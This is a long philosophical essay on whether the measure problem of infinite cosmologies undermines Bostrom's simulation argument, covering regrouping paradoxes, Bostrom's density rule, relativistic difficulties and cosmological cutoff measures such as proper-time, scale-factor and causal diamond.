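# The measure problem as an objection to the simulation argument

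## The simulation argument and why an infinite world threatens it

The simulation argument concerns how likely it is that we live in a computer simulation. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to run ancestor-simulations, almost none of the survivors care to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of a civilisation's own past, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. The argument does not settle which of the three claims is true, and Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence, or degree of belief, roughly evenly among them.

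The simulation argument depends on the fraction of observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. If there are finitely many observers, this fraction can be found by counting. But some cosmological models describe a world with infinitely many observers, because space, time or the number of universes is infinite. In such a world, the fraction has no value until someone chooses a measure, a rule that gives each kind of observer a share of the total, with the shares adding up to 1, even when there are infinitely many observers of each kind. Different measures give different shares, and no agreed principle selects one. Cosmologists call this the measure problem and face it whenever they try to work out which observations are common or rare in an infinite world, and it is also an objection to the simulation argument.

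### The argument of 2003

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and argues that an advanced civilisation would have computing power to spare. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. Such a computer could run an ancestor-simulation in one second with about a millionth of its capacity.

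The rest is bookkeeping, with these quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of all human-level technological civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage.
- f_sim, the simulated fraction, is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

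An average civilisation contributes H unsimulated people and f_P × N × H simulated ones, so

f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

and H cancels. Bostrom then splits N into f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I, the average number that the interested ones run. Since N = f_I × N_I,

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated people for each unsimulated person. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million. The product is then 100, and f_sim is 100/101, about 0.99. To bring f_sim down to a half, f_P f_I would have to be one in a million. Because N_I is extremely large, Bostrom concludes that f_P ≈ 0, or f_I ≈ 0, or f_sim ≈ 1.

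To get from this claim about populations to what anyone should believe, he adds the bland indifference principle: if a fraction x of observers like you live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which kind you are, your credence that you live in one should be x. In symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x. He supports it with an analogy. Suppose x per cent of people carry a sequence in their junk DNA that only a gene test can detect. Someone who has not taken the test should be x per cent confident of carrying it, even though people's minds and experiences differ. He also appeals to betting. If almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, almost everyone wins.

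The principle covers only the question of which observer you are. It does not require people to spread their belief evenly over rival theories whenever they lack evidence, and Bostrom says that this protects it from Bertrand's paradox, in which an even spread gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. Some philosophers reject even modest principles of this kind. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues against a close relative, partly on the ground that indifference principles tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical situations. One can accept the bland principle in full and still raise the measure objection, which challenges the assumption that f_sim has a value to use in the principle.

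### Where the argument assumes a finite world

The 2003 paper does not mention infinite populations. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) explains that he left the issue out deliberately, and grants that if there are infinitely many simulated and infinitely many unsimulated people, the ratio between them "is not defined".

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) made the assumption explicit while repairing a different fault in the formula. Cancelling H is legitimate only if civilisations that run simulations had, before their posthuman stage, about as many people as civilisations that do not. Suppose one civilisation of 1,000 people dies out, and another of 10 people survives and simulates its history once. The formula puts the simulated share of people at one third, but the true share is 10 in 1,020, or about 1 per cent. The paper's first patch assumes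 that the two average populations do not differ by an astronomically large factor (a million, in the worked version). The second counts only people at a comparable point in history, for instance the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the making of the first one-megahertz processor.

Both patches still depend on counting beings. In a note, Bostrom and Kulczycki assume "that everything is finite" because complications arise when one assigns probabilities and applies indifference principles over infinite sets of outcomes. Their appendix also supposes that the whole history of the universe contains finitely many beings.

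Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, offers a new argument that we probably live in a simulation, and it has the same limit. The argument requires only that, supposing I am unsimulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high among those living on something like 21st-century Earth. A small chance of an enormous number of simulations is enough, so simulated people need not actually outnumber the rest. But an expected ratio is a sum over the possible values of the ratio, each weighted by its probability, and the ratio is undefined in a world with infinitely many people of both kinds. Thomas therefore assumes in a footnote that the number of people in question is finite, and calls the assumption non-trivial. Thomas keeps it in the published version, *Simulation Expectation* (2024), remarking that infinite populations raise "general and serious problems" for any reasoning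 from frequencies.

### The same people, grouped differently

In a simple world that illustrates the problem, every civilisation has 1 unsimulated history and 999 simulated ones, all with the same population. If there are n civilisations, the fraction of people who are simulated is 999n/1000n, which is 0.999 for any finite n.

Now suppose there are infinitely many civilisations. We can label the unsimulated histories U1, U2, U3 and so on, and the simulated ones S1, S2, S3 and so on. The first civilisation has U1 and S1 to S999, the second has U2 and S1000 to S1998, and so on. Each row below sorts all these histories into groups.

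| Grouping | First group | Second group | Simulated share of every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By civilisation | U1 with S1 to S999 | U2 with S1000 to S1998 | 0.999 |
| One to one | U1 with S1 | U2 with S2 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | U1 to U999 with S1 | U1000 to U1998 with S2 | 0.001 |

Every history appears in exactly one group in each row, and no one moves, dies or comes into existence between rows. This regrouping fails in a finite world, because with ten civilisations, one-to-one pairing uses up ten simulated histories and leaves 9,980 without partners. In the infinite world the partners never run out, and the choice of grouping can produce any share between 0 and 1. This is close to the dependence on carving that the bland principle was supposed to escape. The betting argument also loses its force, since infinitely many people win and infinitely many lose whichever way they all bet.

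*Densities in Infinite Sets (Simulation Argument)*, a pseudonymous forum post by RogueAI (2019), states the objection plainly but then mistakenly infers a 50/50 chance from the fact that both sets are countably infinite. Equal size in the set theorist's sense means only that the members of the two sets can be paired one to one, and they can also be grouped 999 to 1 in either direction. Giving each observer the same probability also fails, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Over a countable infinity of observers, they sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is any larger.

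A defender of the argument may well say that the grouping by civilisation is the natural one, since those 999 simulations run on that civilisation's computers. Perhaps it is. But to say so is to choose a measure, and neither the formula nor the bland indifference principle supplies the choice. (Bostrom prefers a different one, which counts observers by their density in space.)

The problem arises only when there are infinitely many observers of both kinds. If a finite civilisation somehow ran its computers for ever, there would be infinitely many simulated observers and finitely many unsimulated ones. Any list of all the observers would then contain no unsimulated ones after some point, so any rule that weights observers equally would give a simulated share of 1. With infinitely many unsimulated observers and finitely many simulated ones, the share would be 0 for the same reason. But if infinitely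 many civilisations arise independently, and each has at least some fixed positive chance of running an ancestor-simulation, however small, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them do. An infinite world will therefore normally contain infinitely many observers of both kinds, unless something makes ancestor-simulations impossible or increasingly rare.

### The objection premise by premise

Published statements of the objection are short. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, comes nearest to a direct one. He points out that the reasoning behind the formula assumes a finite number of observers overall, and that the fraction "will also be undefined for infinite populations". Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

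1. The bland indifference principle yields a credence that you live in a simulation only if f_sim has a value.
2. The world contains infinitely many simulated and infinitely many unsimulated observers with human-type experiences.
3. In such a world f_sim has no value until one chooses a measure.
4. Different measures give f_sim different values, and neither the simulation argument nor any agreed principle selects one of them.
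5. So in such a world the principle yields no credence that you live in a simulation.
6. f_P and f_I are fractions of civilisations, and where infinitely many civilisations fall on each side of the line they too have no value without a measure.
7. So the claim that f_P ≈ 0, or f_I ≈ 0, or f_sim ≈ 1 is not established for such a world either.

The first premise follows from the way Bostrom states the principle, and he has since conceded the third. Chalmers also accepts the third but does not think it very damaging. He raises it as the last of six quibbles about the formula and suggests that limiting proportions can perhaps deal with it. He worries more that the formula leaves out unsimulated robots and posthumans who have human-type experiences. The dispute is therefore over the fourth premise. If there were a good reason to prefer one measure, the objection would amount only to a request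 that Bostrom name it.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim that nobody has established, and someone who is unsure of it loses only part of the simulation argument. Suppose you give credence 0.6 to an infinite world of this kind and 0.4 to a finite one in which f_sim is 0.999. The finite case contributes about 0.4 to your credence that you live in a simulation. The infinite case could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6, and the principle doesn't determine how much. Unless something other than a ratio can fix a credence, all you can conclude is that your total is between about 0.4 and almost 1.

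The objection affects steps 6 and 7 as well as the move from populations to belief. If infinitely many civilisations survive and infinitely many perish, "f_P ≈ 0" is neither true nor false as it stands. N_I has the same problem because it is an average over what may be infinitely many civilisations that run different numbers of simulations.

Choosing a measure does not automatically restore the three-way conclusion either. In the world of the table, every civilisation survives and every survivor runs simulations, so f_P and f_I are both 1 on any measure, and the formula gives an f_sim of 0.999. Yet a measure that follows the reversed grouping puts f_sim at 0.001. On that measure all three of Bostrom's alternatives are false, and raising the number of simulations from 999 to a trillion lowers f_sim further. The reversed grouping is too contrived to be a serious rival, but it shows that the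 formula is a result about finite totals. Anyone who applies it to an infinite world has to check that their way of counting observers fits their way of counting civilisations.

### Simulations in the literature on infinite worlds

Paul Davies made an early connection between simulations and infinite worlds in *Multiverse Cosmological Models* (2004), where he treats simulations as a problem for the multiverse. He considers eternal inflation, a cosmological model in which rapid expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions like ours. Among so many habitable universes, he argues, some fraction will almost inevitably contain beings who build simulated worlds. Each real universe with the technology could simulate a limitless number of fake ones, so the fakes greatly outnumber the real ones, and ours is probably fake. But if our universe is a simulation, we have no reason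 to think its physics holds anywhere else, and cosmologists arrived at the multiverse by extending that physics.

When Davies says "greatly outnumber", he is comparing fake universes with real ones one real universe at a time, which is the table's grouping by civilisation. Elsewhere in the paper he says that probabilities "cannot be properly defined" without a measure, but he is discussing the values of physical constants and does not apply the point to his count of fake universes. If the measure objection is sound, it blocks his argument against the multiverse at the same step as it blocks Bostrom's argument.

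Alexey Turchin suggests that a mind's weight depends on the energy used to compute it. This is a separate issue, because it would change the count of simulated observers even in a finite world.

Max Tegmark (2007) makes the connection in the opposite direction. In a parenthetical remark in *The Mathematical Universe*, he says the chance that we are simulated "further complicates" the measure problem, the cosmologist's task of computing what is common and what is rare across an infinite world, which he describes as unsolved. Simulated observers are one more population to weigh in that calculation, and a measure that covered them would also determine what fraction of observers are simulated.

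## Bostrom's reply: counting by density

In the FAQ, Bostrom answers the objection by proposing a measure, which compares the densities of simulated and unsimulated people instead of their totals.

### The rule

Start at any point in spacetime and draw a hypersphere around it, the four-dimensional counterpart of a sphere, with radius R. Let f_R(A) be the fraction of all the observations inside it that are of kind A. Then let the hypersphere grow. Bostrom calls the value that the fraction approaches the typicality of A:

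typicality of A = lim f_R(A) as R → ∞

This is the limit density of A. If every hypersphere contains finitely many observations, each fraction can be found by counting, without dividing infinity by infinity.

To determine which simulated people a sphere contains, Bostrom locates them at the physical computer that ultimately runs their simulation, even if that simulation runs inside another. Their apparent position would not work, because the galaxy around them may be only an image on a simulated sky. The sphere therefore starts at the computer that ultimately runs our simulation and expands at the bottom level of reality, the level that nobody is simulating.

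Bostrom gives no worked example, but the rule can be applied to the world in which every civilisation has 1 unsimulated history and 999 simulated ones. For simplicity, this example uses ordinary spheres in a space that does not change with time, and assumes that civilisations are spread evenly through it and that each keeps its computers within a light year of its planet. Almost every civilisation in a large sphere is then wholly inside it, and 0.999 of that civilisation's histories are simulated. The exceptions have their planet on one side of the sphere's surface and some of their computers on the other. They make up at most about 0.6 per cent of the civilisations when the radius R is 1,000 light years, and 0.0006 per cent when R is a million light years. This percentage approaches zero as R grows, so the rule gives 0.999 in the limit.

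The rule also explains what is wrong with the other groupings. Pairing histories one to one matches the 999,000th unsimulated history with a simulation run by the 1,000th civilisation, and the distance between partners grows without limit along the list. However large the sphere, its surface separates the partners in a sizeable share of these pairs. If the members of every group stay within some fixed distance of one another, the grouping agrees with the density, which in this world gives a share of 0.999.

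The values of f_P, f_I and N_I come from the same spheres. Inside any one sphere, the 2003 formula is ordinary arithmetic, apart from the civilisations at the surface. So where all the limits exist, Bostrom's three-way conclusion holds for densities much as it does for finite totals.

### What the rule requires

The limit has to exist, which it does if the world looks roughly the same everywhere on a large enough scale, but not in every infinite world. Suppose people live in nested shells of space that alternate between holding only simulated people and only unsimulated people, and each shell holds nine times as many people as the whole region it encloses. As the count extends outward, the simulated share keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11, so it has no limit.

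The limit also has to be the same from every starting point. Take a line of towns numbered in both directions from town 0, in which towns n and −n each have 2^n people. Everyone to the east is simulated and no one to the west is. Spheres centred on town 0 give a simulated share of 1/2. Spheres centred one town east give 4/5, and spheres centred one town west give 1/5, because the outermost towns always hold most of the people. This cannot happen if people are spread throughout space and there is a maximum population density, since moving the centre affects only the people near the surface. The share depends on the centre only when the population grows something like exponentially with distance.

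*Anthropics in infinite universes*, a forum post, proposes nearly the same rule, but by definition its rule assigns a probability only where the limit is the same from every starting point. Bostrom instead prescribes a starting point for simulated people, and it is hard to see what this achieves. The choice of point matters only if the limit varies, and in that case you would have to know that you are simulated, and on which computer, before you could work out how confident to be that you are simulated.

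The rule also requires a bottom level. Bostrom says one could modify it for an infinite regress of simulations within simulations, but he does not say how. Even if there is a bottom level, we may know little about it. He notes elsewhere in the FAQ that its physics might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. Its geometry might also be unfamiliar, and then astronomy done inside a simulation would be weak evidence of whether the density exists.

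Finally, the density rule is incomplete until someone decides how to count observations in simulations that run faster than real time. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, count the time that observers spend in a given condition, but they leave open whether this means physical time, subjective time or something else, such as the complexity of the changes in an observer's physical state. The choice makes a large difference for simulations. Suppose an unsimulated history lasts 100,000 years, or about 3 trillion seconds, and a computer runs each of its 999 simulations in one second. The simulated share is 0.999 by subjective time but about 3 in 10 billion by physical time. Bostrom's talk of observations suggests something closer to subjective time, since a simulated person presumably makes as many observations in a lifetime as anyone else. This difficulty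 would also arise in a finite world, so it is not part of the measure objection.

### The case for spheres

Dorr and Arntzenius offer the best defence of counting in spheres, though they do not discuss simulations. In their example Chessboard, black and white houses alternate across an infinite plain. One person is born in each house and spends twenty years locked inside without knowing its colour. It seems natural that, while locked in, you should assign probability 1/2 to your house being black, and limit density gives the same answer.

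Their version of the rule covers worlds in which every finite region contains finitely many observers with finite lives, and in which no one travels further than some fixed distance. If the share of observer-time spent in a given condition approaches the same limit from every centre, that limit should be your credence that you are in that condition, before you have any other evidence. They admit that one can list the inhabitants of Chessboard so that the share of black houses approaches any value at all. But the lists that give a value other than 1/2 have to make ever larger jumps across the plain, and are much more complicated to define. They argue that if simplicity can make one scientific theory more credible than another, it can also favour one way of counting.

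A critic might say that simplicity is relative, because one could redefine distance so that a list that jumps from place to place becomes a series of neat spheres. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that physics uses the real distances, not the invented ones, and that almost any theory looks simple in a language designed to make it so.

They also argue against the principle that reordering people should make no difference to anyone's credence, which the regrouping problem depends on. The inhabitants of Chessboard can be listed, endlessly in both directions, so that every third person lives in a black house. If order makes no difference, you should be as confident that you live in a black house as that the next person on the list does, or the person after that. Exactly one of the three of you does, so your credence must be 1/3. But the inhabitants can also be listed so that every fifth person lives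 in a black house, and the same reasoning then gives 1/5. They conclude that the only consistent way to keep the principle is to be certain that there are not infinitely many observers, and they give it up because nobody is entitled to that certainty.

An objector could instead keep the principle and deny that you have any definite credence about the colour of your house. This applies the measure objection's own conclusion to houses. Whether it is tolerable depends on how odd it seems to have no definite credence in the Chessboard case, and most people will probably find that very odd.

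### When two simple rules disagree

Chessboard is an easy case because the simple ways of counting all agree. They disagree in Uneven Road, another of Dorr and Arntzenius's examples. Houses line an infinite road, 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting by density gives a probability of 100/101 that you live in the west, because every 10 kilometres of road holds 100 houses there and 1 in the east. Counting outward from the wall, adding one house in each direction at every step, gives 1/2.

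Dorr and Arntzenius find the first answer somewhat dogmatic, because it treats living in the thinly settled part as strong evidence against the whole description. They cannot see what general principle would support the second. They advise taking a weighted average that gives simpler rules more weight. Equal weights would give about 0.75.

The same conflict can arise over simulations. If the houses are replaced by civilisations, and those in the crowded west run no simulations while each one in the east runs 999, density gives a simulated share of 999/1,100, or about 0.91. Taking civilisations in equal numbers from each side gives 999/1,001, or 0.998. The gap is smaller than in the original example because simulations far outnumber the western civilisations under either method. In general, if there are k civilisations without simulations for each one that runs N of them, the share is N/(N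 + 1 + k), which falls below a half only when k is about as large as N. Bostrom's argument relies on N being astronomically large, so ordinary unevenness in where civilisations live weakens it little, though exponential differences in population could weaken it a great deal.

### Bostrom's doubts about density in ethics

Bostrom has criticized the use of density for another purpose. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) asks how moral theories that add up good and bad can rank actions if the world contains infinite amounts of both. One option is to take the good minus the bad inside a hypersphere, divide by its size, and let the hypersphere grow. He calls this approach "woefully incomplete" and "a non-starter considered on its own".

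Some of his reasons have no bearing on credence. He points out that a large world should be better than a small one with the same density of good, but a credence depends only on proportions. He also points out that no individual can change the density of an infinite world, so the rule would give no moral guidance unless combined with another principle. But a person can have a belief about the simulated fraction without being able to change it.

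The complaint that value-density is incomplete applies only in part to the fraction of observers who are simulated. Value-density fails in a world where the amount of good at each location keeps rising, because the density then has no finite limit. But if civilisations get steadily more crowded with distance and each runs 999 simulations, the number of observers per cubic light year has no finite limit, yet the simulated share still approaches 0.999 so long as the crowding does not grow too fast. Neither measure covers many universes that share no background space, a possibility Bostrom mentions, because a sphere expanding in one never reaches the others.

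Bostrom's remaining complaint is that density makes the arrangement of people matter. If two out of every three guests in a hotel with infinitely many rooms are happy, there are infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many unhappy ones, so they can swap rooms until only one in every three is happy. This halves the density of happiness, although no guest feels any different. Bostrom regards this as a serious problem for a utilitarian, who thinks it makes no moral difference where people live.

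A version of this problem arises for simulations. Suppose that engineers move the computers, over greater and greater distances, until each neighbourhood of space holds 999 unsimulated histories and 1 simulated one. The simulated share by density is now 0.001 instead of 0.999, although the same people exist and none of them has noticed anything. Counting by density implies that if you learned of the move, you should become almost certain that you are not simulated. It is hard to believe that the location of the computers could matter so much. Still, the doubt is weaker here than in ethics. Moving every computer by less than some fixed distance would leave the density unchanged, so the problem arises only if there is no limit on how far the computers are moved. And if Dorr and Arntzenius are right about reordering, any rule that yields a credence in an infinite world must depend somehow on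 how people are arranged.

### Spheres in relativistic spacetime

The most damaging problem for the rule as Bostrom states it comes from relativity, where the separation between two events is the interval s. For events separated by a time t and a distance d, s² = c²t² − d². Because of the minus sign, events that are very far apart can have a very small interval. An event a million years from now, and about 5 million kilometres short of a million light years away, is only one year from here and now by this definition. There are equally close events at every greater distance, so the region within one year of us extends infinitely along the paths that light would take.

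Dorr and Arntzenius point out that the nearest thing to a sphere in relativistic spacetime is a region bounded by hyperboloids, and that such a region will generally contain infinitely many observers. The fraction f_R(A) is then undefined even for a small R, so the rule fails before any limit can be taken. *Infinite Ethics* has the same fault, since Bostrom explicitly measures the radius there as a spacetime interval.

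The FAQ refers readers for details to *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002), but that paper offers no density rule. Bostrom begins by saying that on the most favoured theories we live in an infinite world. Yet when he states his principle, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in a suitable class, he assumes for simplicity that their number is finite. He sets the issue aside again in an interview with Carroll, *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, where he asks listeners to imagine a universe that is enormous but finite.

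The repair is fairly easy if matter is spread evenly on large scales. One can take a ball of galaxies as they are today, count everything that ever happens in that expanding region, and then repeat the count with a larger ball. This works if finitely many observations ever occur in each region, and it gives 0.999 in the standard example. But it relies on a natural way of dividing spacetime into space and time, which an evenly filled universe has and an eternally inflating one does not. *Anthropics in infinite universes* concedes that "radius" is undefined in relativistic spacetime and suggests that different definitions of probability answer different questions. For the simulation argument, this suggestion amounts to accepting the objection's fourth premise, unless one of the cutoffs that cosmologists have designed for relativistic spacetime turns out to be better than the rest.

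## What the measures used in cosmology would do to the count

### How eternal inflation produces infinitely many observers

Inflation is a burst of extremely rapid expansion that, on most current accounts, came before the hot early universe. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, describes how it can go on forever. Space starts in a false vacuum, a high-energy state that drives the expansion. This state eventually decays in scattered places, where bubbles of a different vacuum form and grow. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares them to the bubbles in boiling water. Each bubble is a pocket universe, and ours would be one of them. As long as the false vacuum expands faster than it decays, its volume keeps growing and new pockets form without end. Each pocket is also infinite in space, so even one may contain infinitely many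 observers.

The infinity in eternal inflation is harder to handle than an endless space with civilisations spread evenly through it. In such a space, one can count the civilisations inside a large sphere, and the few near its surface hardly affect the result. Eternal inflation makes the population grow exponentially. If the population doubles every minute, about half of everything that happens before the cutoff happens in the last minute, however late the cutoff comes. Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov and colleagues, in *Probabilities in the inflationary multiverse*, give this as the reason the results depend on how one draws the cutoff surface.

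Dorr and Arntzenius have an example with the same feature, which they call the Cliff. If you count its houses from north to south, the share of black ones approaches 1/3. If you count from east to west, it approaches 4/7. One layout that would produce both figures has village n lying n kilometres south and n kilometres west of a starting point, with 2^n pairs of houses, one black and one white. In every pair the black house stands a kilometre further south than the white one, and in half the pairs the white house stands a kilometre further west than the black one. Counting southwards, you reach each village's black houses together with the next village's white ones, which are twice as many, so the black share approaches 1/3. Counting westwards, you reach half of the white houses one village late, which gives four black houses for every three white. A lag of one kilometre would make no difference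 on an evenly settled plain, but here it halves the weight of every house that lags, because each village is twice as large as the one before. Neither direction looks simpler or more natural.

### Four measures and their failures

The **proper-time cutoff** is an early and simple proposal. It uses imaginary dust scattered over a finite patch of space, with each grain falling freely and carrying an ordinary clock that starts at zero. The measure counts every observation made before the clocks read t, and then t grows without limit. The ratios between the counts of different kinds of observation approach values that don't depend on the initial patch.

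Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, explain why these values are wrong. The fastest-inflating regions set the growth rate of the whole multiverse, and they may grow severalfold in about 10^-43 seconds. Our pocket is about 13.7 billion years old. For every pocket that has reached this age before the cutoff, there are about exp(10^60) that have reached only 13 billion years, because the multiverse had 700 million more years in which to produce them. Almost all observers should therefore find themselves in a younger universe than ours, a result known as the youngness paradox. The effect is so strong that the typical observer would be a "Boltzmann baby", a chance fluctuation in the hot, dense first moments of a pocket. The paper tries several modifications of the measure, and none removes the conflict. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation,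 Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, cite Tegmark's calculation that under proper time, the probability of seeing background radiation colder than 3 kelvin, as we do, would be 10^(-10^56).

The **scale-factor cutoff** uses the same dust but measures time by its expansion. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) defines time as t = ln a, where a is the factor by which distances between neighbouring grains have grown. The cutoff comes when the dust has thinned to a chosen density. One unit of this time is an e-fold, which stretches distances by a factor of about 2.7 and volumes by about 20. Every expanding region grows by the same factor in each unit, so the fastest-expanding regions lose their advantage. Guth and Vanchurin put the growth rate of the relevant population at slightly less than 3 per e-fold.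 At the present rate of expansion, an e-fold takes roughly 14 billion years in our universe, so a bias towards youth remains but is far too weak to detect.

The **causal diamond** measure doesn't need a global clock. In *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, Bousso follows the path of a single freely falling particle and counts only what happens in the region that can both receive signals from the path and send signals to it. He is motivated by black holes, where physicists run into paradoxes if they use a single description for two regions that cannot communicate. The result depends on where the path begins, which some consider a drawback. In one of Bousso's examples, vacuum A always decays to B, and B decays to a final vacuum Z, except for a small probability ε that it returns to A. The probability assigned to B is 1/2 if the path starts in A, but about ε if it starts in B.

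Under the **pocket-based** measure of Garriga and colleagues, one calculates how common each type of pocket is and then how many observers a pocket of that type contains. *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* counts those observers in a fixed comoving volume, a region that expands along with the matter in it, and notes that the region's size does not affect the comparison. Within a single pocket, this is very close to Bostrom's limit density adapted to an expanding universe.

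Boltzmann brains provide another test of a measure. Even empty space in an accelerating universe has a temperature, about 2.3 × 10^-30 kelvin in our case, so fluctuations will occasionally assemble a brain with a full set of false memories. Freivogel estimates that an exact copy of the Earth would take 10^10 × e^(10^92) years to appear. But if our vacuum never decays, a comoving region will contain finitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. If the brains dominate under a measure, you should expect your next experience to be incoherent. What we see remains orderly, which is strong evidence against such a measure.

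De Simone and colleagues think that Boltzmann brains probably outnumber ordinary observers under the pocket-based measure. They also object that this measure favours extreme values of physical quantities that we observe to be moderate. The scale-factor and causal diamond measures avoid the first problem only if every vacuum decays faster than it produces Boltzmann brains. Freivogel considered this condition consistent with what was known but easy to overturn. If Boltzmann brains with human-type experiences dominate, the simulation argument fails too, because they are unsimulated observers and f_sim is close to zero however many simulations civilisations run.

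### What a delay does to simulated observers

Simulations run later than the histories they copy, so a cutoff in an exponentially growing world gives them less weight. The calculation below is an illustration and not a published result, though Guth and Vanchurin use the same exponential weight for experiments of different lengths.

Suppose that each unsimulated history leads to N simulated ones, all of which run after a delay Δ. Suppose also that the number of unsimulated histories before a cutoff at time t grows as e^(γt). At the cutoff, only the histories that are at least Δ old have had their simulations. They make up a fraction q = e^(−γΔ) of the total, so there are Nq simulated histories for each unsimulated one, and

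f_sim = Nq / (Nq + 1)

The cutoff time t has dropped out. Moving the cutoff outwards brings in the missing simulations, but it also brings in new histories whose simulations are still missing. With N = 10^9 and γ = 3 in scale-factor time, the results are:

| Delay | Weight q | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| A million years at today's expansion rate (0.00007 e-folds) | 0.9998 | 0.999999999 |
| 6.9 e-folds | 10^-9 | 0.5 |
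| 20 e-folds | 9 × 10^-27 | 9 × 10^-18 |

The share falls to a half when the expansion has multiplied volumes by N, which for a billion simulations takes somewhat more than 100 billion years. Squaring N, to 10^18, only doubles that time.

Proper time gives a completely different answer. Guth and Vanchurin put 1/γ at about 10^-38 seconds if the fastest inflation occurs at the energy of grand unified theories. A delay of 2 × 10^-37 seconds would then bring f_sim to a half, and N would have to be about e^(10^38) to compensate for a delay of one second. The youngness paradox has already ruled out this measure, so this particular result is not a concern. But it shows that a simple, well-defined cutoff that physicists once favoured can reverse Bostrom's conclusion.

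The formula gives every history the same N, treats each history as a single event, and assumes a constant growth rate, but its most important simplification is the single delay. If delays vary, q becomes the average of e^(−γΔ), and the earliest simulations dominate it. If each civilisation runs only a million of its billion simulations in the first few million years and leaves the rest until the universe is colder and computation needs less energy, the early ones are enough to keep f_sim above 0.99999. Under the scale-factor cutoff, f_sim falls to a half only if civilisations run, on average, no more than about one early simulation each.

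The result for very late simulations depends even on how scale-factor time is defined. De Simone and colleagues point out that scale-factor time, if defined locally, almost stops inside a galaxy, because a galaxy no longer expands. Computers that stay in their home galaxy then accumulate almost no delay in 100 billion years, and f_sim stays close to 1. If scale-factor time instead follows the average expansion, as it does in De Simone and colleagues' calculations, f_sim falls to about a half. They say it is unclear whether the local definition is the right one to impose.

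The causal diamond replaces the gradual discount with a boundary. In an accelerating universe, it counts roughly what happens inside the horizon around the particle's path, as *Multiverse Understanding of Cosmological Coincidences* (2009) explains for a close relative of the measure. A simulation has full weight if its computers are inside the horizon and none otherwise. Hardly anything leaves in a million years, but after 100 billion years the expansion has carried away everything except the group of galaxies bound to the particle by gravity. If the diamond at first held M such groups, and the particle is equally likely to belong to any of them, q is about 1/M and falls no further while the group lasts. With N = 10^9, f_sim would be 0.999 if M were a million and 0.001 if M were a trillion.

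The pocket-based measure counts observers over the whole future of the comoving region, so late observers count as much as early ones. f_sim is then N/(N + 1), just as in a finite world. But counting late observers in full also lets in Boltzmann brains. The measure was originally meant to count only observers who evolve in the aftermath of a bubble's formation. That restriction would exclude Boltzmann brains, but we would then have to decide whether simulated people qualify.

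The three measures that avoid the youngness paradox give almost identical results for simulations that run within a few million years, provided that all pockets are alike and Boltzmann brains do not dominate. This counts in Bostrom's favour. A critic needs nearly all simulations to run extremely late, or must look at how the measures weight different types of pocket.

Bousso's three vacua show how that could matter. Suppose that civilisations arise equally often in pockets of types B and Z, but only those in B can build large computers, and each civilisation in B runs 10^9 simulations. If the path starts in A, f_sim is almost 1. If it starts in B and ε is 10^-30, there are about 10^30 civilisations without simulations for each one that runs them, and f_sim is about 10^-21. Bousso expects the rates of different decays to differ by exponentially large factors, so ε could be this small. The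 defender can reply that people in Z would see different physics, and that f_sim should cover only people whose observations are like ours. That reply works unless the two types of pocket differ in something we have not yet measured that limits large computers.

### The paradox of the sleepers

Guth and Vanchurin found a puzzle with the same structure as the delay calculation. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people will sleep for a minute and which for an hour. On waking, neither knows how long they slept. By common sense, each should assign a probability of 1/2 to having had the short nap. But if the universe expands by a factor Z during the extra 59 minutes, there are Z short-nap awakenings before the cutoff for every long-nap awakening, and the probability becomes Z/(Z + 1). If the experimenter then sends both back to sleep without telling them anything and wakes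 them just after the hour is up, the probability returns to 1/2.

Simulated people correspond to the long sleepers, except that each short sleeper now has N partners instead of one. If Z is the growth over the delay Δ, so that q = 1/Z, the formula above becomes f_sim = N/(N + Z).

Bousso, Freivogel and two colleagues responded in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) that the odds shift because the cutoff is a real event. Some long sleepers never wake because time ends during their nap, so waking gives a sleeper new information. On this view, many civilisations reach the end of time before they can run any simulations. The measure objection would then no longer apply, since a world that ends has finitely many observers and f_sim is an ordinary fraction. But this reply requires accepting that time ends, and Freivogel himself wrote a year later that predicting this without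 any obvious physical mechanism "seems wrong".

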